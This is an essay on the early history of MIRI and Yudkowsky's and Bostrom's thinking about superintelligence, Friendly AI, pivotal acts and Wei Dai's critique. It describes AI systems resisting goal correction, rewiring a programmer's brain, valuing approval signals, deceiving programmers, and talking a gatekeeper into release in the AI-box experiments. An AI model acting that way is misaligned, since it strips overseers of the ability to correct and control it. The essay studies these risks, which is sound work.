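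According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Eliezer Yudkowsky set up a mailing list for "Singularitarians" in March 1999. That September he told its members about "The Plan to Singularity", then called "Creating the Singularity". In May 2000 he rushed out a new version of his technical design, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, in time for a meeting of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization. The Singularity Institute was founded on 27 July with money from Brian Atkins, one of its co-founders.

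In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, one of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky describes the strategy from 1996 to 2000 as getting "a superintelligence, any superintelligence, as fast as possible". He was open to evolved programs, collections of rules of thumb, open-source software or anything else that might work, preferably all at once in something like the Manhattan Project. Being open to any method made sense if every superintelligence would turn out good.

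### The argument of 1997

Yudkowsky sets out his reasons for expecting a good outcome in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If nothing has value, then no outcome is better than any other, and no choice can be a mistake. People can ignore this possibility when they decide what to do.
2. If something does have value, a superintelligence will discover what it is. People have failed to, and the question is probably too hard for them.
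3. A mind that discovers what is right will do it.
4. Therefore people should build a superintelligence, and they should do it soon, in case disaster comes first.

The argument also applied to warnings that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. By its logic, these critics had to mean either that wiping out humanity was the right thing to do, which they gave no reason to think, or that there was no right thing to do, in which case they could not object to building the machine.

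The standard philosophical objection to the idea that a mind could work out what to do by pure logic is that a conclusion about what ought to happen needs a premise about what ought to happen, which logic does not supply. The young Yudkowsky replied that the same kind of argument would prove that nothing exists, since every cause needs an earlier cause, and yet things do exist. He grouped morality with existence and consciousness as "hard problems" that were probably linked and lay beyond human concepts, perhaps involving new physics. His evidence was that people had worked on them for 2,500 years without success. Good had pointed to the same failure in 1982 when he suggested asking an ultra-intelligent machine about ethics. Like Good, Yudkowsky needed the machine to give the right answer, but he also needed it to act on that answer.

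The third premise came from a childhood argument with adults, who told Yudkowsky that intelligence had nothing to do with being a good person. According to the opening post of the series on Read the Sequences, he thought this was mere denial. He had used his intelligence to work out his own code of ethics, and nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma (a puzzle about when to cooperate with somebody who might betray you) to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence would imply "supermorality". The chimpanzee example shows that moral reasoning takes some intelligence, but not that more intelligence makes anyone behave better.

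### The argument as a calculation

Some invented numbers make the logic easier to check. Suppose there is a 50% chance that anything has value. If something does, a future in which a superintelligence promotes it is worth 100, and a ruined world is worth 0. Suppose also that waiting carries a 40% risk that a war ruins the world before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Building at once is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30, so people should build at once. If there is only a 1% chance that anything has value, the two figures shrink to 1 and 0.6, but building at once is still worth more. The possibility that nothing has value adds the same amount to both figures, so it can't affect which is larger. Yudkowsky observed in 2008 that a world in which every outcome was worth exactly 100 wouldn't affect the comparison either.

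Now suppose that values exist but a mind can know about them without caring, and that a superintelligence that doesn't care would ruin the world by using everything in it for some other purpose. Suppose also that a machine built in a hurry has a 30% chance of caring, and one built after years of careful work has an 80% chance. Building at once is then worth 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15, and waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 100 = 24. Waiting is now the better choice, even though the risk of war is as high as before.

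| Assumption | Chance that a hurried machine cares | Chance that a careful one cares | Building at once | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any superintelligence does what is right | 100% | 100% | 50 | 30 |
| It need not, and careful work helps | 30% | 80% | 15 | 24 |
| It need not, and careful work does not help | 30% | 30% | 15 | 9 |

Hurrying is better whenever the chance that a quickly built machine will care is greater than the chance that a carefully built one will care multiplied by the chance of surviving the wait. In the bottom row, people doubt that the machine will be good but don't know how to improve its chances, so they should still hurry. To justify slowing down, somebody has to refute the third premise and also show that work on the machine's goals would do enough good to make up for the dangers of delay.

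### Bostrom's objection

Nick Bostrom argued against the third premise in December 1998, when he was 25 and Yudkowsky was 19. A message that Yudkowsky (1998) sent to the Extropians' list contains both sides of the exchange.

Bostrom was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". He wrote that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and he did not see why this should stop being possible above some threshold of intelligence. He was willing to grant that a sufficiently intelligent being could recognise good and bad, but thought that whether it would be motivated to act accordingly was a separate question. He therefore wanted people to give superintelligences strong moral drives and a moral system that placed great value on human survival.

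This is most of what Bostrom later called the orthogonality thesis. The underlying idea is at least as old as David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone does not move anyone to act, and can only tell people how to get what they already want. Some philosophers still disagree, and hold that anyone who fully understands that an act is right must be moved to do it, at least insofar as they are rational. Even if they are right about the word "rational", the danger remains. A machine that is irrational in their sense, such as a paperclip maximiser, can still be superb at prediction and planning, which is what makes it powerful.

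Yudkowsky told Bostrom that building in moral drives was "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the programmers got the values wrong, or if two values conflicted, since the AI might then try to remove the source of the conflict. He also asked Bostrom to define "human". With too rigid a definition, a machine that valued human survival might keep people alive for trillions of years and forbid them to change themselves even enough to relieve their boredom. He thought early mistakes would either cancel out or compound, and he expected them to compound if values were imposed. He wanted the programmers to have the AI look for correct answers by "a tight chain of pure logic" instead. He gave what he called "AI coercions" a 1% chance of leading to paradise in a case where the alternative was extermination.

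That figure explains his haste better than faith in machines does. If careful work on a machine's values has a 1% chance of success, instead of the 80% used in the calculation above, then waiting is worth 0.3 and building at once is worth 15. Building at once would still be better even if a hurried machine had only a 1% chance of caring.

Bostrom thought Yudkowsky was far too pessimistic about this. He considered the risk of an endless, boring hell "pretty slim", and thought clever safeguards could make it even smaller. For example, he suggested a clause that would let people overrule the machine's other laws by democratic decision. He bet that Yudkowsky could think of some good safety measures if he tried.

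Bostrom saw that a superintelligence would not be good unless somebody made it good, but he seems to have expected this to be fairly easy. Yudkowsky saw how badly a simple statement of human values might go wrong in a very powerful machine, and he took this as a reason to leave the values out. In 1998 neither man had combined Bostrom's point about motivation with Yudkowsky's point about difficulty, as the modern concern does.

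*Re: FAQ Additions*, a post from early 1999 apparently also by Yudkowsky, has the same mixture of alarm and confidence. It distinguishes goals that programmers impose on an AI at the start from goals that follow from what the AI knows. It warns that imposed goals might drive an AI insane, and describes the harm from a failed change of goals as "unbounded catastrophe". But it argues that a simple calculation of that harm should keep the AI careful until it became superintelligent, after which "fallibility is no longer an issue". The post does not address why an AI that started without any goal would care about avoiding a catastrophe.

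### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Bostrom's objection did not persuade Yudkowsky at the time. *That Tiny Note of Discord* traces his change of mind to a different thought he had in 2000 about the first premise: some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. On his theory, nobody's wishes mattered in that case. But people with such wishes would have a reason to oppose his project and back one that respected them, and he couldn't bear the thought of anyone fighting over the Singularity. He thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and would presumably prefer to live. It seemed wrong to take Atkins's money for a project that might disregard this preference.

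He therefore began considering how to give an AI a fallback morality, to use if it found that pure logic did not supply one. He meant this as a small repair to a theory he still believed. But he was now trying, for the first time, to work out in technical detail how to put values into a machine, and he credits this practice, rather than his reasons for starting, with everything that followed.

By 2001 he called the repair "Friendly AI" and was writing a long design document, *Creating Friendly AI*. He still thought of Friendly AI as a contingency plan. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action*, he explains that having this plan made it easier to doubt his original one, because he could admit a 10% chance, and later a 20% chance, of having been wrong without concluding that the world was doomed. But it also let him avoid rethinking his strategy. He dropped the idea of an open-source crash programme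 built on self-modifying rules of thumb. He still wanted to move quickly, share all information, and have the institute start programming as soon as it had enough money.

The institute's activities fit this description. In July 2001, the institute launched a project to develop Flare, a programming language for AI, a month after he published version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI*. It abandoned Flare in 2003.

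Yudkowsky dates the final break to some time after he wrote a paper on the structure of human intelligence in 2002. A reader, Emil Gilliam, had pointed out that his ideas about AI closely resembled his ideas about people. Yudkowsky answered that engineers probably could not build a completely alien mind. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, his view changed because of a science-fiction story that he never finished writing. In the story, an imaginary physical effect made certain outcomes happen without thought or evolution. He saw that human intelligence, natural selection and this imaginary effect all produced improbable results by narrowing the future to a small part of what was possible. He called any process that does this an optimization process.

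This mattered because people tend to imagine that anything with a goal also has wishes, and perhaps the wisdom to revise them, but it is hard to imagine this of a physical effect. Yudkowsky now pictured an AI as a process that predicts the results of its possible actions and takes the one whose result ranks highest by some measure. Someone could put in any measure, and the AI's skill at finding actions that ranked highly by it would not lead it to correct a bad one.

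He then looked back at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. As far as he could make sense of the design, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. One might expect this of a machine that is searching for its purpose, because computers and energy help with almost any purpose. The machine would gather them first, and if there were no purpose to find, it would never put them to use. Steve Omohundro and Bostrom later described the same tendency to gather broadly useful resources in machines that do have goals.

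The last thing Yudkowsky gave up was his wish to hasten superintelligence. In a later post on Read the Sequences, he describes the moment when his "childhood technophilia finally broke". He had argued that if his project slowed down to work on safety, others who cared less about safety would get there first. He came to see that his project could be the best in the world and still kill everybody.

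### Do the documents bear him out?

Yudkowsky gives good reason to doubt the details of his account. He admits in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he is not sure what order the events happened in, let alone in what year, and that people who were there have corrected him once. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he asks readers not to make him reread his old writing because it is too painful. He seems to have reconstructed the 1997 argument largely from memory.

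The main claims of the later account hold up. Yudkowsky did object in 1998 to building values into an AI, and more fiercely than that account suggests. Bostrom had said that people would want to make sure the machines were kind to humans and let them upload their minds. Yudkowsky called this every bit as immoral as torturing children to death.

He was less certain, however, than the figure in the 2008 posts who thinks that any superintelligence will automatically do what is right. He told Bostrom, in effect, that he "hoped and prayed" an AI would arrive at the correct answers. If superintelligences turned out not to be bound by morality, there would be "a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except by building one. He had therefore noticed the possibility that would defeat the argument, and decided to take the risk. He also compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that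 nobody could stop, though somebody might get run over trying to slow it down. Someone who believes the Singularity is unstoppable has little reason to dwell on doubts about where it will lead.

*That Tiny Note of Discord* also makes Yudkowsky's change of mind look more solitary than it was. He describes discovering the flaw in his theory alone, and doesn't mention that Bostrom had questioned the link between intelligence and morality two years before. Bostrom's objection may have had no effect on him, or he may have forgotten it. Either way, he had heard the right objection long before he accepted it.

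In the AI-box experiments of March and July 2002, Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a box and tried to talk a volunteer "gatekeeper" into releasing it. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he succeeded both times. Two games between acquaintances can't establish much about real machines, but they show that he already took seriously the possibility that an AI might be dangerous to release. This also fits his memory of growing doubts in 2001 and 2002.

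He also admitted the mistake well before he told the story of it. In *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2004), an email to another mailing list, he mentioned in passing that he had been wrong about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences).

### When did the institute change its aim?

Wikipedia's article on the institute dates its new focus on risk to 2005, which conflicts with MIRI's date of about 2003 and with the "Friendly" purpose in the early tax filings. Most of this disagreement goes away if we distinguish working on Friendly AI from believing that an AI would be dangerous without that work.

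Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI came first. He says that he began thinking about a fallback morality in 2000. On 1 September that year, five weeks after the institute's founding, he declared large parts of "The Plan to Singularity" obsolete because his technical strategy had changed. He released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* in April 2001. The word "Friendly" in the institute's tax filings is compatible with this timeline, and it may not date from the founding. American charities file these forms after the end of the year they cover, so the institute probably wrote the entry for 2000 in 2001, when *Creating Friendly AI* was under way or complete.

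Some modern descriptions make the early institute sound more safety-minded than it was. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes the September 2000 version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* as a design for an AI that keeps its original, human-aligned goals as it improves itself. Yudkowsky had cited the 1998 version to Bostrom in support of the opposite policy. He may have thoroughly revised it by 2000, or the timeline's description may reflect later ideas.

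Yudkowsky changed his mind between April 2002, when he announced a draft of the paper on human intelligence, and May 2004, when he was already calling "optimization process" a more accurate name than "artificial intelligence" for what he hoped to build. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he asks how he could have missed something so obvious for six years. Counting from 1997, that gives 2003, so MIRI's date is about right for his change of belief. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* also gives the same order of events as he does, saying that he found out he was wrong while looking into the Friendly AI problem.

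The institute's work and beliefs had both changed before 2005, but it became more visible that year. It moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February and gave talks on AI and existential risk, including one at Stanford University. An outsider might well have noticed its new purpose only then.

The institute still wanted to build a superintelligence itself, but Yudkowsky no longer thought that just any superintelligence would be acceptable. In April 2003 he told a mailing list that the institute needed bright programmers and an executive director, and that he was planning a book on rationality to attract talented people.

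### Bostrom's early papers

Bostrom reached a similar position, though as far as his published work shows, he never believed that a superintelligence would be good by nature. His first paper on the subject, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, written in 1997, is mostly a forecast. He estimated the computing power of the human brain and argued that machines would probably surpass people within the first third of the twenty-first century. In the exchange of December 1998, he told Yudkowsky that he hoped to use the Christmas holiday to write a paper on how to control a superintelligence, but he doesn't seem to have written it.

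He returned to the danger in a 2002 paper on existential risks, which listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might end. In his example, somebody asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The paperclip maximiser followed in his 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, where he recommended that people make friendliness the machine's highest goal. He was confident that a machine that started out friendly would stay that way, because it would not want to become unfriendly. He said much less about how to specify friendliness, the difficulty Yudkowsky had pressed him on in 1998.

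In 2003, Bostrom also still saw a case for building superintelligence quickly, similar to the one that had persuaded Yudkowsky. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both nanotechnology and superintelligence, whereas a superintelligence that came first might deal with the dangers of nanotechnology. He concluded that people would probably run the least risk by building superintelligence as soon as they could, provided they took great care.

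## How did the Singularity Institute plan to build a safe AGI itself?

After Yudkowsky stopped believing that every superintelligence would be good, the Singularity Institute planned to find out how to make a good one and then build it. Its people described this plan from 2001 until about 2013. Around 2016 they scaled the plan down to a limited AGI that would carry out one decisive task, though it is less clear whether they expected to build it themselves. By the end of 2020 they had lost most of their hope in the research, and they now want governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence.

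| Period | What the institute wanted | Who would build it | What would make it safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | A self-improving AI that becomes a superintelligence | The institute, with Yudkowsky as lead researcher | A goal system that accepts correction |
| 2004 | A superintelligence that acts on humanity's considered wishes | The institute | Goals that come from humanity as a whole |
| About 2013 | A world-altering Friendly AI | The institute or a close equivalent | Mathematical research before any building |
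| From about 2016 | A limited AGI for one decisive task | Disputed | A narrow task, and an AI that people can correct |
| Since 2023 | No superintelligence until people understand it far better | Nobody | An international halt |

### The design of 2001

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that the institute aimed to create a "seed AI", an AI built to improve its own design until it far surpasses people. He expected to lead the research once coding began.

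Yudkowsky wanted a design that would stay safe even with bad luck. To him, caution meant assuming that the AI would be powerful rather than weak, much as a bridge engineer assumes heavy lorries rather than light traffic. He assumed that the AI might become superintelligent within weeks or hours, that it would have its own nanotechnology, and that nobody could control it by force. He also assumed that its programmers would make fundamental philosophical mistakes.

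A list of rules would contain those mistakes, so he looked for a goal system that could recover from them. He illustrated the difficulty with a programmer who tells an AI to love its mother and father. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer, who objects and tries to change its goal. By its current goal, the AI should refuse, because it would make fewer copies if its goal changed. The programmer then tries giving it the goal of satisfying the programmer, and the AI proposes to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction.

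Yudkowsky's solution began with what he called external reference semantics. The AI would treat its goals as guesses about something outside itself, much as a person's belief about the colour of the sky is a guess about the sky. It would treat whatever the programmers said about right and wrong as evidence about whether those guesses were correct.

In his numerical example, an AI is 90% sure that an action is Friendly. It expects the programmer to condemn 90% of unfriendly actions but only one in 10,000 Friendly ones. In 100,000 such cases, the programmer would condemn 9,000 unfriendly actions and 9 Friendly ones. If the programmer condemns the action, the AI should therefore be 99.9% sure (9,000/9,009) that it is unfriendly. Such an AI has a reason to accept correction, because correction helps it do what it was already trying to do.

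Yudkowsky saw that this was not enough. The AI has to believe that its programmers know what is Friendly, and it believes this only because they said so. He called the circularity "not fatal" but "irreducible and real". A badly built AI might also come to value the approving messages themselves and find ways to produce them.

He therefore wanted the AI to learn the reasons behind its programmers' judgements too. If a programmer based a moral judgement on a sound principle and a factual error, the AI could keep the principle, correct the error and reach a better judgement.

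The last part of the design dealt with mistakes in the design itself. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to view its own code as people's attempt to build something good, and to repair whatever had gone wrong in the attempt, much as someone who means to type "friendly" and sees "frqendly" on the screen corrects the typo. In principle, the AI could even replace his theory with a better one.

He also wanted the outcome to be the same no matter who programmed the AI. He imagined laying all human minds on top of one another. Selfish wishes would mostly cancel out, since each person wants to favour somebody different, but wishes for fairness and altruism would reinforce each other like the light waves in a laser beam.

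This is a serious attempt at the problem, and it anticipates later proposals for machines that are uncertain about their own objectives. But it describes how an AI should think without showing how to write a program that thinks that way. Yudkowsky called his main conclusion recent and "still very tentative". He also relied on the AI having no tendency to rationalise, a tendency he regarded as a product of human evolution.

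Yudkowsky expected the AI to eventually be able to predict everything its programmers might tell it. After that, their words would give it no new information, so its goal system had to be able to correct any remaining errors itself by then. In case the AI improved too fast, he suggested a counter that would track its improvements, shut it down if there were too many, and page the programmers. If it normally made 1,000 improvements a day, for instance, 50,000 within 24 hours would trigger the shutdown. He also described a "flight recorder" that would let people reconstruct any past state of the AI and search for the moment when it decided to deceive them, though he doubted that the institute could afford one at first.

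He thought a successful AI might well become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for all the matter in human space. It would prevent anyone from harming people without their consent, and otherwise leave people alone. He argued that without a Sysop, somebody would sooner or later create a murderous superintelligence, or a private world in which to torture others. But he left the AI to decide whether to become one, because the decision depended on facts the programmers did not know.

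### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a more definite answer to what a superintelligence should do, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. "Volition" means what people would want on reflection, which can differ from what they ask for. For example, someone who reaches for a glass of poison, thinking it is water, wants to drink water.

The procedure has roughly four steps:

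1. The AI learns what people want, what they believe, and what sort of people they would like to be.
2. It works out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together.
3. It looks for wishes on which these improved versions of people agree. Where they disagree, or where the prediction is too uncertain, it holds back.
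4. It acts on the shared wishes. One of them might be to replace this procedure with a better one.

The second step is the main difference between this plan and the superimposed minds of 2001. An AI told in 1700 to promote the values that most people shared might have made slavery permanent, while one that worked out what those people would have thought with more knowledge and reflection might have abolished it.

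The proposal reduces the programmers' influence, but they still decide whose minds count, including whether animals or future people have a say. They also decide what "knowing more" involves, and people might end up with different values depending on the order in which they learned things. Perhaps the improved versions of people would agree on very little. Even with a perfect description of the goal, the programmers would still have to solve the engineering problem of making a machine pursue it.

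### From a small team to a pivotal act

According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute mainly built communities from roughly 2006 to 2012, including the rationality movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. In 2013, when it became MIRI, it turned to "agent foundations", mathematical research on how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. It also tried to help other alignment researchers get off to a good start.

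The institute kept its ambition to build an AI through these changes. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, by then MIRI's executive director, wrote that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI "or at least, a functional equivalent" creating Friendly AI. Supporters of the plan argued that a small team could be more careful than a large one. The researcher Carl Shulman said around 2011 that a main reason to keep the team small was so that it could abandon any design it could not show to be safe, a step Yudkowsky called "halt, melt, and catch fire".

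A participant in the online discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* recalls that the researchers intentionally changed their goal around 2016, but is not confident of the date. They had wanted to design a "sovereign", an AI that would act on humanity's extrapolated wishes and shape the whole future. Their new goal was a limited AGI, good at science and engineering, that would let its makers correct it or shut it down. This AGI would stabilise the world so that people could take their time over the full problem. The participant expected those people to be uploads, human minds copied into computers.

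The stabilising step is a pivotal act, a single action large enough to end the danger that someone else will build a misaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky's examples included uploading people and running them at high speed, preventing hostile superintelligences from arising, and melting all GPUs, the specialised chips that run most modern AI.

A limited AGI is easier to design, because an AI that has to do one physical job needn't understand what makes a human life good. But its safety depends more on its owners' restraint. When Yudkowsky described a task AGI, he warned of "ongoing moral hazard", since its users could be tempted to misuse it for as long as they had it.

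It also had to be far ahead of every rival. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI in the mid-2010s, recalls that her colleagues expected AI to improve so abruptly that even an inefficient, restricted AGI would have no competition. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with them. If progress is gradual, others will have systems almost as capable and can resist or undo the act.

The chosen act might not have worked even without resistance. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai points out that people would start making new GPUs the day after someone destroyed the old ones. He says that melting GPUs was only an illustration and that Yudkowsky kept the task he had in mind secret, but Dai thinks that task had similar problems.

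### Confidential research and the turn to policy

From 2017 to 2020, MIRI focused on a new programme that involved more engineering. For about four or five years, it kept its research confidential by default, partly because it feared that a better understanding of AI would help people build powerful systems as well as safe ones. Outsiders therefore had little to judge the work by.

In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, announced that the programme had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Their loss of hope does not show that the approach could not work, much less that nobody can solve alignment. A reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* made a similar point, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment and that many of them shared the same assumptions.

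MIRI's leaders drew a gloomier conclusion, and spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and writing up their views. In 2023 they made policy and public communication their priorities. They had previously put more hope in a technical solution, partly because an international ban looked so hard to achieve. The public response to ChatGPT and to Yudkowsky's warnings made a ban seem a little less unlikely. MIRI (2024) told donors that without an international effort to suspend research on the most advanced AI, an "extinction-level catastrophe is extremely likely".

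Not all of the staff agreed with the new priorities. In a published dissent, Lisa Thiergart argued that MIRI was better at research than at campaigning. She wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards.

### Was building AGI the real plan?

There is strong evidence that, for its first decade or so, the institute meant to build an AGI. The evidence includes the 2001 statement, the tax filings that gave the institute's purpose as creating a Friendly AI, and a video of Yudkowsky that appeared online in 2011. In the video, he says his job is to figure out how to build a Friendly AI and then "go and actually build one". He gives the institute's reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

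Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, remembers the plan differently. He spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about ten years, and he understood their plan to be solving the alignment problem, creating a large public field of people who could contribute, and helping important decision-makers think more clearly. He objected when Dai wrote that MIRI had planned to "take over the world" with a Friendly AI, and Dai changed the text to say that MIRI had planned to build a "world-altering" one.

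Taylor's account lies between these. She remembers suggesting that MIRI might use AI to make billions of dollars, and being told that it had to be "much bigger than that to fix the game board". Her colleagues were clear that a pivotal act would need an aligned AGI, but she did not claim that MIRI would necessarily build it. She thought they were at least advising others to consider it, and the secrecy made it hard to know how big a part they expected to play.

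The recollections are mostly compatible because they cover different years. Habryka got to know MIRI after the period Dai describes, and says he understands the confidential years much less well. Dai adds that people at MIRI probably differed in their intentions, and that Yudkowsky was the most eager to build an AI himself and the most influential.

The institute never announced an AGI design that it was ready to build. It abandoned its programming language in 2003 and spent years on community-building and mathematics. From 2019 to 2023, the institute, by then called MIRI, spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year. Building an AGI was a sincere long-term aim, but most of the staff's daily work would have been much the same if they had expected somebody else to build one.

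### Wei Dai's objections

Dai is a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money. He argues in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that the plan of about 2013 would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy. One of his five reasons is that the plan encouraged rivals to join the race, and the other four concern the plan itself.

**Untested philosophy.** A sovereign AI would have depended on its makers' metaethics, meaning their view of what moral claims are and what could make them true. Yudkowsky claimed to have solved this, but philosophers have argued about it for centuries without agreeing. Dai thinks nobody should build a controversial answer into an AI, especially against a deadline. One reader questioned how much professional philosophers' opinions are worth if their field has bad incentives, but conceded that other people being wrong doesn't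 make one's own theory right. Dai accepts that the objection has less force against a limited AGI, but thinks such an AGI would still depend on unsettled ideas about how to make decisions.

Dai argues that a small team would miss dangers, and compares the problem with cryptography. Experts have published proofs that a code is secure, and the code has been broken years later because the proof assumed something false about what an attacker could do, even though the whole profession had been free to check it. A small team working fast and in secret on a harder problem would probably do worse. A sensible team would therefore never become confident enough to switch its AI on, which would make the plan pointless, and a team that did switch it on would be reckless.

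"Pointless" is too strong, because a team that never switches on an AGI can still learn how hard the problem is, publish its findings or warn others. MIRI has since done some of this. But Dai is right that the team could not safely have trusted its own checks. When a former participant in the research argued that experts can sometimes know a system is secure, Dai replied that he would want thousands of leading researchers to examine the design over years or decades. MIRI could not have arranged such a review in secret.

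The plan would at some point have given a few people the power to change or destroy the world. Yudkowsky had partly addressed this concern in 2001 by arguing that an AI, unlike a human dictator, has no evolved tendency to abuse power. That argument applies to the finished AI but not to the people building it, who could give it different orders before they finished.

**Lack of public consent.** Dai thinks most people would not have trusted MIRI, or any group like it, if they had known of the plan. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky considered what a project should do if its AI suddenly began improving itself. Unless society had grown used to the idea, he wanted the project to tell only the institute's adviser on Friendliness, because he feared a worldwide panic. Secrecy would also have prevented anyone else from objecting.

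### The reply that every alternative was worse

Several people in the discussion of Dai's post agreed that the plan was dangerous but still defended it. One said the argument for the plan had always been that it was very bad but all the others were worse. Listing the plan's faults doesn't answer this argument, because everyone already knew about them.

This defence depends on what the alternatives are and how accurately the team judges its own chances. Suppose, using invented numbers, that things have a 5% chance of going well if the team leaves AGI to others and a 20% chance if it launches its own. Launching is then the better choice, even though it fails four times out of five. But if a worldwide pause would raise the chance to 30%, launching is a mistake. And if the team believes its chance is 20% when it is really 2%, it will launch when it should not. It might make this error because,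 as Dai says, people tend to think of themselves as good and careful and of others as reckless.

The person who defended the plan at greatest length thought that superintelligence needs good ideas more than computing power. If so, somebody will eventually build it, because nobody can police ideas. An international project would be fairer, but it too would have to rely on disputed philosophy, and it would still miss some hidden dangers and give a few people enormous power. If superintelligence instead needs huge data centres, governments can find and inspect them, and a pause becomes a more realistic alternative.

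### Enhancing human intelligence first

Dai preferred to produce cleverer people before anyone built smarter-than-human AI, and to let those people solve the problem. In 1993 Vernor Vinge had listed enhanced human intelligence as one of several routes to superhuman minds. In 2004 Dai suggested that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and studying ways to amplify human intelligence. He later proposed investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann. Everyone would try to delay AI until those children had grown up.

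In embryo selection, doctors create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, read their genes, and implant the one with the best predicted result. Shulman discussed an iterated version in 2009, in which scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the chosen embryos' cells, combine them into new embryos, and choose again. Nobody would have to be born between rounds, so scientists could in principle fit several generations of selection into a few years.

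The main objection is that intelligence helps dangerous research as well as safe research. Most of today's geniuses do not work on alignment, and the defender quoted above thinks they have done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI. A world with more of them might reach the same disaster sooner. Parents or scientists could try to select for good judgement too, but the science to do so does not exist, and nothing would make people choose cautious children over ambitious ones. Dai's plan therefore depends heavily on delaying AI. Otherwise, the children would grow up too late to help, or would join the race to build it.

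In a 2008 paper Yudkowsky gave reasons to doubt that enhancing people was easier or safer than building a Friendly AI, but he did not claim to be very confident and said he might "switch jobs" if somebody found a better technique. Enhancement still attracted little work. Dai suspects that Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for building an AI discouraged it, but says he has no direct evidence. Another participant recalls meeting people who wrongly assumed that MIRI was already working on enhancement. The association with eugenics probably also discouraged work on it.

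Soares and Yudkowsky have since come to agree with much of Dai's position. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, both think that people at their present level of ability should not attempt alignment. They would rather humanity first enhance itself, for example by uploading, and leave the problem to the smarter people this would produce.

### Could anyone have known at the time?

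Anyone could have made the objections about philosophy, power and consent in 2004, because they needed no experimental evidence. The danger of hidden mistakes was also familiar, because Yudkowsky had designed his whole goal system around it. Dai says only that he now has a better name for the idea. But the passage he quotes from his 2004 criticism is much milder than his 2025 post, since it suggests a better use of the institute's resources and does not call the plan reckless.

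It was harder to know that the alternatives were better. In 2004 no well-funded company was openly racing to build AGI, so there may have been time to try something slower. But selecting human embryos for intelligence was not yet practical, and hardly any politician had heard of the problem that a pause in AI development would address. Someone who expected a few clever programmers to produce a superintelligence without warning could reasonably have doubted that embryo selection or a pause would come in time.

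I think the objections were strong enough in 2004 to rule out a secret launch by a small team, but they did not show that the institute should avoid studying how to build a safe AI. It could have publicly committed not to launch one without outside scrutiny and wide consent. Dai does not recall anyone at MIRI saying, while the institute was pursuing its plans, that nobody should build AGI.

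## What did other AGI projects of the 2000s plan to do about safety?

Few of the other people who set out to build AGI in the 2000s thought they had to solve safety first. Ben Goertzel, who wrote at length about safety, planned to teach his machine good values as it developed, and to work out a theory of machine ethics by studying its early versions. Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on mathematical theories of intelligence that apply to any goal, good or bad. Hugo de Garis thought a vastly superhuman machine would almost certainly not care about people, whatever its makers did.

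They belonged to a small community that adopted the name AGI to distinguish its aim from that of other AI research, which mostly produced programs for particular tasks. Goertzel founded the community's conference series, which began in 2008. At the 2009 conference, Seth Baum and colleagues asked 21 attendees when an AI would pass a Turing test, in which a machine must be mistaken for a human in conversation. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the median answers as a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. So if these people put off safety, they didn't do so because they thought AGI was centuries away.

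### Goertzel's plan to bring up a moral machine

After his first AI company, Webmind, collapsed in 2001, Goertzel designed a system called Novamente. In an essay on its morality, Goertzel (2002) took the danger seriously. He thought it plausible that an AGI would set off an intelligence explosion, which people on the futurist mailing lists called a "hard takeoff", perhaps within hours or over years. He did not want the Earth to fill up with machines that felt about humans as most humans feel about cows and sheep.

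Goertzel's plan relied on a distinction between basic values, which are abstract, and derived values, which apply them to particular cases. For example, nearly everyone values human life, but people in different countries draw opposite conclusions from it about capital punishment. Goertzel believed that minds are most stable when their abstract ideas control their concrete ones. He therefore expected that a machine that kept rewriting itself would keep abstract values and lose narrow rules.

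Goertzel had the same objection to Yudkowsky's 2001 design, which made friendliness to humans the machine's highest goal. He thought that goal was too specific to be the highest, and unnatural for a nonhuman mind. He thought self-modification was extremely likely to destroy it, but admitted that nobody had a theory good enough to calculate such chances.

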